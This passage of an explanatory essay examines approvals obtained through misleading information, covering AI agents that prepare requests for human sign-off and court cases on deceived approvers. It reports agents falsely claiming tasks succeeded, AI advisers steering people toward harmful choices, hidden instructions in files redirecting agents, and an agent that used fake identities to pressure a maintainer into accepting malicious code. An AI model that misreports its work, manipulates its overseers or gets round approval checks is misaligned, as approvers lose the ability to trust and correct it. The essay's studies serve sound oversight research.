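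She will therefore treat silence as a score of about 2.6. A contractor gains by hiding a 1 or a 2 but loses by hiding a 3, so nobody has a reason to change what he is doing. Although she is as sceptical as the evidence allows, 20 of the 50 contractors with a certificate still hide it successfully. If 90% had certificates instead of half, silence would be more suspicious, and only those with a 1 would gain by hiding it.

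A supplier can hide more bad news when it is more believable that nobody checked. This favours a contractor who inspects privately and keeps no list of his inspections. Suppose that a single inspection of a healthy line has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If he runs ten independent inspections, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. He can then submit an alarming result, which is genuine. The official would read it very differently if she knew about the other nine inspections. Researchers register medical trials in advance to expose this kind of selection, which is also a reason to record what a request left out as well as what it included.

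The theory also assumes that people draw the right conclusion from silence, but many do not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for senders who expect to benefit from doing so. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would respond. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

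Even moderate trust stops the step-by-step argument. In the original example, where every contractor has a certificate, suppose the official takes silence to mean a score of 2.5. Contractors who scored 1 or 2 will then stay quiet. Their true average is 1.5, so she overestimates them by one point on average, and none of them has a reason to correct her. The senders in the experiment judged the receivers' responses well, so it would be unwise to assume that contractors won't notice her mistake.

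The finding about feedback is encouraging for an official who handles dozens of similar requests a month and later learns the true condition of each line. But many important approvals lack this repetition or feedback. An approver may face a particular kind of decision only once in a career, and the action can destroy the evidence. Once the official has shut down line 4 and it has cooled, she cannot find out whether it would have started a fire.

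## What happens when an AI system prepares the case for approval?

The grid official's contractor could slant a request, but other people still ran the sensors and kept the records. An AI agent can do all of this work. It is a program built on a language model that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. Suppose the grid company puts one in charge of monitoring its lines. The agent reads the sensor data, concludes that line 4 is too hot, proposes a shutdown, and writes the summary and the request that the official signs. Her approval is supposed to check the agent, but everything she knows about the case comes from the agent.

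An agent that prepares the case for approval can introduce any of the four errors. It might invent a reading, leave out line 5, mistake a forecast for a measurement, or describe one command and run another. A careless summary or a hidden instruction in a file it reads would be enough to cause this, even if the agent had no aim of its own.

An agent may also control whether a person is asked for approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that browses the web and works with files. A language model judges whether each proposed action is irreversible or harmful enough to need human approval. It is instructed to ask when unsure, but if it wrongly judges an action harmless, no one gets the chance to refuse it.

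### The Claude Code study

The largest test of how people handle such requests comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes software. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for many customers to a setting in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

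A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

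| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If commands had needed to pass both the check and the testers' review, the testers would have stopped only six that the check missed, and 110 would still have gone through.

The testers saw the dangerous command in plain text. Approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous, so it was inaccurate, but the inaccuracy made the request look worse than it was. Anyone who read the prompt carefully had enough information to refuse. The study therefore measures attention rather than resistance to deception. It cannot show how many testers would have caught a dangerous command with a reassuring description, although there is no reason to expect they would have done better.

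Testers also seemed to become less attentive during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop could be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic's best-known figure, that users approve 97% of permission prompts, describes Claude Code users in general, not these testers. It proves little by itself, because most requests are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too. More informatively, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans over taste, but they evidently read some of what they approve.

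Anthropic sells the agent, which can do more work with fewer interruptions, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also were not risking their own code. And Anthropic does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the same sessions; a check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous one. Its data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even allowing for all this, 13.6% is a very low rate for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

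### Requests that look harmless

An accurate request can also be dangerous because of something the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

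The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
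| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect of the action and earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers facts that an ordinary prompt leaves out. The benefit of rearranging those facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

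These volunteers knew their job was to review requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Someone who sees one bad request in a thousand would probably be less alert. The extra facts also came from a separate recorder that logged what the agent did, rather than the agent's description of it. Extra detail would not have made the log more trustworthy if the agent had written it.

Many real prompts resemble the first row of the table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working with users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, the agent acted without an approval prompt. Some of these users had turned approvals off to avoid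 answering hundreds of prompts per session.

### Checking an agent against its own account

Most agents also produce a running description of their steps, which the approver can read before accepting the result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a technology company supervise an agent, Magentic-UI, in this way. One participant asked it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve supervised attempts ended with a wrong answer.

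The researchers then designed a clearer display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another twelve people. These participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer, by 0.85 standard deviations. These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, even though one of its steps had gone wrong.

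In a larger experiment, *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with AI agents that had been tampered with. In one task, choosing the best applicant for a post, a hidden note in one CV biased the agent's ranking. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered yes or were unsure. The figure was 20% with a constant reminder beside the agent's replies, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified what had happened.

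The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the overall result, because the researchers describe three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. They also argue that experts are more vulnerable than other users, but the gap was small (6.8% against 9.6% with the general warning), so it is safer to conclude that expertise did not help much.

### Advice with a hidden aim

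The people in that experiment relied on agents that an outsider had corrupted. Other researchers have instead told an AI system to favour a particular outcome and measured how far people followed it.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. Each participant read about a hypothetical problem, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and rated four options, one good and three harmful. They then talked with an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One version of the agent tried to help the user. A second had a hidden goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

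In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the helpful agent, 61.4% with the agent that had only a hidden goal, and 59.6% with the agent that also had the added tactics. In emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The effect size for the difference between the first two agents is 0.68 in both settings, measured by Cohen's h, which compares percentages and conventionally treats 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The paper's abstract gives the financial rates for those two agents as 35.8% and 62.3%, but the reported effect size matches the figures in the results section.

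The agent therefore needed only a goal, not a list of tactics. Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial problems, 13% of participants whose agent had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. However, the choices were imaginary and the products had no brand names, so participants had little to rely on besides the descriptions and the agent's advice. An official who knows her own grid should be harder to influence.

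Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave 2,012 regular e-book readers a real choice. Participants picked one book from a large catalogue and could later keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column of the table gives participants' average accuracy in naming the promoted books, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

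| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

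The AI's arguments nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, while ranking alone had little effect. The labels reduced the rate by less than six percentage points, which could have been chance. Hidden persuasion was weaker, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by picking at random. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the others, and following the AI's advice did most people little harm. People might resist more if a bad choice could hurt them.

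*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a much longer experiment that seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers built a chatbot and, after people had used it for four weeks, randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. It shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, those effects corresponded to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

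The quiet version had few chances to persuade anyone. Although the researchers tried to steer conversations towards the economy, it never mentioned basic income to 40% of its users. Velez and colleagues conclude that short experiments overstate the danger to democracies, which is reasonable for everyday chat. Approvals lack this safeguard because the request itself raises the topic, as when a system asks to shut down line 4. In a side experiment closer to that situation, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later.

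Even a short AI summary can influence readers' views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on disputed public issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position than those who saw none. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment that is closer to formal approval. People who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI advice chose from the groups equally often.

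### What training on approvals can teach

In most of these experiments, someone deliberately gave the AI a slant. An AI system might also learn to mislead approvers without being told to, if its developers train it on approvers' reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

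In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues analysed what happens when those people see only part of the situation. Suppose the grid company's agent has to inspect the data for 100 lines, and it completes 80 inspections and fails at 20. A reviewer who sees only its reports approves every "completed" and rejects every "failed". The agent gets 80 approvals if it reports accurately and 100 if it reports every inspection as completed, so training on approvals favours the false reports. They called this deceptive inflation. They also described the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real work to make its good performance more visible. They proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of training must lead to one or both problems.

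Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a related concern on real people the same year. They used ordinary human-feedback methods to train language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, and did not tell the models to mislead anyone. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but evaluators with only a few minutes to check became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers and 18 points more likely to accept incorrect programs.

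Researchers have since looked for similar behaviour in agents that report on their own work. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares what nine models did with what they reported, in 477 tasks that put them under pressure and in matched tasks that did not. The rate of deception varied widely between models. Of the three types in the benchmark (falsification, concealment and equivocation), falsification was the most common for most models. Some reports claimed success after the work had failed, and others left out limitations the agent already knew about. In a case from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent's tools failed when it tried to cancel a login credential. It correctly noted that it did not know whether the credential still worked, but then reported the job as completed. An official who approved the next step based on that report would have been misled about the system's security.

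*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analyses they should stop because the evidence is invalid. Experts read a sample of the final reports and estimated that 47% (range 31% to 61%) relied on the invalid evidence anyway. Some of the other agents made the same error in their working but left the flawed figure out of the report, so it would not have misled the approver.

All three tests use situations designed to cause trouble, so their rates do not apply to everyday work. They also cannot show that training on approvals caused the behaviour, because an agent may overstate its results just as people do. But the argument from 2024 gives a reason to worry about using approvals as training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which a tired person approves whatever is easy to skim, developers treat the approval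 as a sign of success, and training then produces more confident, oversimplified requests. The paper does not measure this loop in a working product. Anthropic's study suggests how unreliable approvals could be as a training signal, since its testers approved more than 86% of commands chosen for being dangerous.

### An agent that put pressure on a maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a real person's approval by deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. A maintainer must approve changes to such a project. The agent created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer recognised the problem and refused.

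AISI found actions beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception came from persistent attempts to complete a difficult task.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately. AISI's report left open whether the agent understood that its targets were real.

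The maintainer did much better than Anthropic's testers, likely in part for reasons that have little to do with talent. The maintainer could read the code and did not have to rely on what the agent or its invented supporters wrote about it. Maintainers also care about their projects, and this one had probably not already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon. Still, this is one case, and AISI warns that in several of the incidents the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

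### Can AI assistance make approvers better?

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that such vigilance can last and write that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on a 1983 argument about industrial automation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when it fails and she has to take over. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse because the user has to pursue her own task, follow a fast stream of technical detail and judge each request as an expert would.

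They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Another objection is that clearer explanations would solve the problem. They answer that explanations can also be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports that reply, since a clearer display left people more confident in their mistakes. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on the preferences of tired reviewers could make the problem worse.

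Their evidence is stronger for the claim that attention drops within a session, which is consistent with Anthropic's figures, than for the claim that people lose skills over months or years. The second claim rests partly on users' own reports and on early research, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. That is a reason for concern, but it does not show that approving an agent's actions makes people worse at approving them in the long run.

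There is also good evidence that AI can help the person deciding. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, people who discussed a purchase with the helpful agent switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases, compared with about 5% with a manipulative one. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked with an AI that tried to push them towards a negative belief. They moved 15.3 points towards it on a 100-point scale without help, and 3.3 points when on-screen warnings identified manipulative tactics during the conversation. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor as an automatic barrier, and for one agent it cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

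These results are compatible with much of what Mitchell and colleagues recommend, including automated checks before a request reaches a person. They disagree with Anthropic about what to do when people approve carelessly. Anthropic's answer is to stop asking them about most actions. Mitchell and colleagues want employers and developers to make careful approval possible. For example, they could have the approver write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, limit how long she works without a break, and choose someone who does not benefit from the action.

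Anthropic has the better case for routine commands, because its check caught far more of the dangerous ones and was not subject to fatigue. But the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and its study gives no reason to think that an ordinary prompt is a good way to review them. An official who approves three shutdowns a year could spend an hour on each and follow every precaution that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but a developer who receives three hundred requests a day would not have time to do that.

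Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors among real requests to see whether the approver catches them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large version of this test, and an employer could run a small one on its own staff. Employers would have to keep records to learn much from it, and few seem to keep them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with AI agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

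## Does an approval still count if the approver was deceived?

The grid official's signature on the shutdown order is real whether a contractor or an AI agent misled her, and other people may already have acted on the order. Courts have long dealt with approvals like this, mostly in disputes about contracts and payments. Whether they treat such an approval as valid depends partly on what the deception was about.

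### Deception about the document or about the reasons

CALI's *Fraud and Misrepresentation*, an American text for law students, describes Edith, who each year signs a pile of greeting cards that Teresa prepares for her. One year Teresa slips in an agreement for Edith to pay City Motors $10,000 for a car that will go to Teresa. It looks like another card, so Edith signs it. Lawyers call this fraud in the factum, or fraud in the execution, because Edith was deceived about what the document was. If Teresa had shown her the agreement openly and lied about the car's condition, that would have been fraud in the inducement, which concerns the reasons for signing.

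Williston explains in *When Fraud Renders A Transaction Void* that the legal effect of deception usually depends on whether the deceived person knew what she was doing. If she believed she was doing something else, the act is void, meaning it never had any legal effect. If she knew what she was doing but was tricked into it, the act is voidable, meaning it counts unless she chooses to set it aside.

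There are exceptions. Williston protects a signer only if they reasonably believe that the document is something else, so a person who could easily have read it may lose the defence. Courts are more forgiving when the signer was unable to read it. *The Law of Contracts*, in a section titled *Negligence As Affecting Fraud In The Execution Party Unable To Read*, describes a void release signed by someone in shock after a railway accident, who gave up all claims for damages after being told that the paper was a receipt for a new suit of clothes. Page notes in *Fraud In Execution As Making Contract Voidable* that some courts are stricter when a fraudster has inserted extra terms into a contract. These courts treat the contract as voidable rather than void and expect the victim to act reasonably promptly.

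Substitution corresponds to fraud in the execution. An official who sees an order for line 4 but signs one for line 7 is, like Edith, deceived about what she is signing. Falsification corresponds to fraud in the inducement, because the official knows she is shutting down line 4 but believes a false temperature reading.

Contract law is harder to apply when information was misread or selected. According to CALI, a misrepresentation can let someone out of a contract if it was either fraudulent or material, so an engineer's honest mistake about an important temperature could be enough. A request that contains only true statements may involve no misrepresentation, although courts sometimes treat a misleading half-truth as one.

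These rules were made for contracts, and an official's order to her own company is not a contract. Declaring an approval void also doesn't reverse what has already happened. Bybit's executives signed a transaction very different from the one they saw, but the blockchain executed it.

### A real instruction obtained by fraud

*Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), decided by the UK Supreme Court, is the leading English case on payments that a customer makes because of a lie. In February 2018, a caller told Dr Robin Philipp that he needed to move his savings to "safe accounts". The caller claimed to work for Britain's financial regulator and to be investigating a fraud at the firm that held his investments. Dr Philipp moved £950,000 to the Barclays account of his wife, Fiona.

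In March, Mrs Philipp went to a branch twice and ordered transfers of £400,000 and £300,000 to company accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each payment, and she confirmed that she wanted to make it. A detective had already visited to warn the couple, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. The police then alerted Barclays, which blocked a third transfer of £250,000. The couple tried to talk the bank into releasing it, falsely claiming that they would otherwise lose a contract. They lost £700,000, most of their life savings.

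Mrs Philipp argued that Barclays should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The High Court dismissed her claim, but the Court of Appeal revived it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the bank on the main point.

Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, began with the bank's basic duty to carry out its customer's instructions promptly, whether or not they are wise. Earlier cases had made an exception, requiring the bank to make inquiries before paying when someone acting for the customer, such as a company's chairman, seemed to be stealing the customer's money. Lord Leggatt explained that nobody gives an agent authority to steal from them, so in such cases the bank must check that the instruction really comes from the customer. Fountain Court's *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026) points out that this explanation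 was new, because the judge in *Quincecare*, the best-known earlier case, had treated the dishonest chairman's order as valid. Mrs Philipp had given her instruction herself, so there was no doubt about its authority.

Her lawyers replied that she had not "really intended" to send money to criminals. Lord Leggatt answered that an intention based on a false belief is still a real intention. He quoted an earlier judge: "Fraud does not negative intention." Deception usually gives the victim a right to set the transaction aside, but only against the fraudster, and Barclays had not deceived anyone.

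The distinction is sound, but it depends on how one describes the action. Mrs Philipp knew the amounts, the country and the names on the accounts, so on the court's description she understood what she was doing but was mistaken about why. She would probably have said that she was moving her money somewhere safe, when she was giving it away. On that description, her mistake was about the action itself. A bank can check an instruction much more easily than a customer's understanding of it, which is a practical reason to prefer the court's description.

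Lord Leggatt also thought that a bank with reliable information its customer lacks, such as a warning from the police, might have a duty to tell her and check that she still wants to pay, though he did not settle the exact rule. The size and destination of the payments could not trigger such a duty, because Mrs Philipp already knew about them. By the same reasoning, a grid engineer who receives a valid order to shut down line 4, but can see that the line has cooled, should perhaps call the official before opening the switch.

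Barclays' contract allowed it to refuse payments that it reasonably connected with fraud, but the court held that this did not oblige it to refuse them. The court let Mrs Philipp continue with one smaller claim, about the bank's delay in trying to recover the money. She reported the fraud on 27 March, and the bank first tried to recall the money on 31 May. The court thought she had only a slim chance of showing that faster action would have recovered anything.

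### Moving the loss without cancelling the payment

Lord Leggatt said that Parliament, not the courts, should decide whether banks must compensate people like Mrs Philipp. Two weeks earlier, Parliament had passed a law requiring the Payment Systems Regulator to set up a reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. The scheme began on 7 October 2024.

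Under the plan as the UK Supreme Court described it, the sending and receiving firms share the loss equally unless they successfully dispute the split. The scheme protects individuals, and small businesses and charities with an income below £1 million. Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) explains that both accounts must be in the UK, and that firms need not pay a victim who was grossly negligent. Firms must reimburse up to £85,000 and may choose to pay more.

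According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the PSR originally planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. Firms can deduct up to £100 unless the victim is vulnerable. The scheme excludes card payments, cryptocurrency and anyone who took part in the fraud. It would not have helped Mrs Philipp, because her money went abroad. Even if she had sent it within the UK, a single claim at the limit would have returned about 12% of her loss.

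Most victims within the scheme get their money back. PSR (2026) reports that firms had returned £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in reimbursable cases. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care. *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (A&O Shearman, 2026) summarises an independent review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which put reimbursement at 97% for claims within the scheme but only 65% for this type of fraud overall, up from 54%. The PSR's 88% is lower than the 97% partly because its total for money lost includes losses above the limit and amounts that firms may deduct.

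The review also estimates that the policy cut fraud losses by £73 million a year and prevented about 35,000 scams. That supports the Consumers' Association's 2016 argument that banks would do more to stop these frauds if they had to pay for them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the research found stronger incentives for firms to invest in prevention, and that outcomes remain inconsistent because some losses fall outside the rules. The PSR planned to consult on changes in December 2026.

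One objection to reimbursement is that customers will take less care if someone else pays. A&O Shearman reports that the PSR saw no evidence that this was a significant problem. The PSR's own figures are weaker evidence, because the share of claims rejected for carelessness reflects how firms judged people who had already lost money, not how cautious everyone else was. The scheme could also tempt people to pose as victims, which Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) calls first-party fraud.

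In the court's view, a bank that pays on a deceived customer's order has still done what she authorised. However, the bank may now have to refund her.

### When a judge relies on a false statement

A search warrant is a judge's approval of a search, based on facts the police supply. The US Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) concerned two detectives who wanted to search the home of Jerome Franks, a rape suspect. They swore that they had spoken to two people at his workplace, who said he often wore clothes like the attacker's. Franks's lawyer said that neither person had spoken to the detectives, and that anything they had told another officer was "somewhat different". Delaware's courts refused to hear this evidence because they did not let defendants challenge the truth of a sworn police statement.

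The US Supreme Court was not persuaded by the state's argument that judges could already question the police and that the threat of a perjury prosecution deterred lying. A judge considering a warrant hears only one side, often in a hurry, and does not know the facts that might contradict the police. If a lie could never invalidate a warrant, an officer who had misled the judge could be confident that lying had been worthwhile.

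Under the Court's test, the defendant must first offer specific evidence that the officer included a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The judge then ignores that statement and asks whether the rest would still justify the search. The warrant stands if it would. Otherwise, the defendant gets a hearing, and if he proves his allegation at the hearing, the judge voids the warrant and excludes the evidence from the search. A trial judge excluded a DNA sample for this reason in a bank robbery case that later reached the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court.

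Careless mistakes by the police do not invalidate a warrant, and neither do lies by a private informant whom the officer believed. But the Court assumed that the police cannot protect one officer's deliberate lie by having an unsuspecting colleague swear to it.

*Franks* was about false statements, but lower federal courts have extended its test to omissions. In *Wilson v. Russo* (2000), the Third Circuit asked whether an officer had left out something that any reasonable person would know the judge would want to hear. It then added the missing facts and asked whether the complete statement would still justify the warrant. This is a good test for approvals based on selected information. If the official's request had included line 4's current temperature of 80 °C and the heavy load on line 5, it would not have justified a shutdown. But someone has to discover what the police left out, which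 is especially hard with surveillance applications because the targets may never learn of them.

### When a manager relies on a biased supervisor

The US Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) concerned Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented his military duties and told a colleague that she wanted to "get rid of him". She gave him a disciplinary warning, which he said was based on an invented rule. Her boss, Michael Korenchuk, later told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had broken the terms of that warning. Buck reviewed Staub's file and fired him. When Staub complained that Mulally had fabricated the allegation behind the warning, Buck did not ask her about it.

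Nobody claimed that Buck was hostile to reservists. American lawyers call a case like this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire and then takes them. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but the appeals court overturned the award because Buck had looked beyond what the two supervisors told her.

The US Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to cause a punishment such as dismissal, and is a proximate (reasonably direct) cause of it. Buck's own judgment did not break that link. If it did, an employer could protect itself by having an isolated official read the file and make every decision. An investigation helps the employer only if it shows that the dismissal was justified without the supervisor's biased report. The jury's instructions had not matched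 this test exactly, and the Court left open whether Staub's case needed a new trial as a result.

Both American tests depend on whether the decision would stand without the tainted material. Both also require more than an honest mistake by the source, so neither would help someone harmed by a simple misreading.

### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion about deceived approvers comes from failing to separate whether the approval was authentic, whether the action should stand, and who is responsible.

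| Situation | Was the approval authentic? | Does the action stand? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith's agreement to buy a car | No, although the signature was hers | Probably not | Not Edith, if the agreement is void |
| Mrs Philipp's transfers | Yes | Yes | Mrs Philipp, unless she can recover the money from the fraudsters |
| A transfer covered by the UK scheme | Yes | Yes | The payment firms, up to the limit |
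| A warrant that fails the *Franks* test | Yes | No | The prosecution, which loses the evidence |
| A dismissal that meets the *Staub* test | Yes | The jury awarded damages | The employer |

Barclays could show from its two phone calls with Mrs Philipp that she wanted to make the payments. That settled whether she had authorised them, but not who ought to bear the loss. In some cases, asking whether the action should stand has no practical use. Nobody could reverse the shootdown of Flight 655, so the inquiry could deal only with responsibility and preventing another one.

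### Blame and the duty to inquire

People often blame whoever was closest to an accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology instead.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored trouble with its filters for weeks and the control room was badly designed.

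Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

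We cannot tell from a few famous accidents how often this happens, and Elish offers a counterexample. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. By then, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen it. Elish is writing about public blame in America, not legal liability, and accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable.

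Her argument applies well to approvers, because a signature makes it easy to find someone to blame. But it does not excuse an approver who ignored a warning. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Staub* for different reasons, thought an official who learns that a report may be biased and accepts it without investigating has in effect handed part of the decision to the report's author. If the official investigates reasonably and finds nothing wrong, he would not hold the employer liable.

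The majority thought this made it too easy for employers to avoid liability, because an investigation that relies on the biased supervisor for its facts leaves the fact-finding to him. That reply is strong, since the grid official would learn very little if she doubted the contractor's temperature reading and asked only the contractor about it.

A duty to inquire also needs limits. English judges have accepted that a bank need not act as "an amateur detective" and that unease alone is not enough reason to stop a payment. In *Quincecare*, the judge said the duty could depend on the payment's size and urgency, anything unusual about it, and the means available for checking it. The same factors can be applied to other approvers. Buck had time to ask Mulally about Staub's complaint and could easily have done so. Captain Rogers had only minutes, but someone beside him could have read the aircraft's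 altitude from a console. The operators at Three Mile Island had no direct gauge to check.

It is fair to blame an approver who had reason to doubt a request and had enough time and a practical way to investigate it. If her employer gives her hundreds of requests a day and no other source of information, most of the responsibility belongs to the employer.

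## What would a record of the approver's inputs contain?

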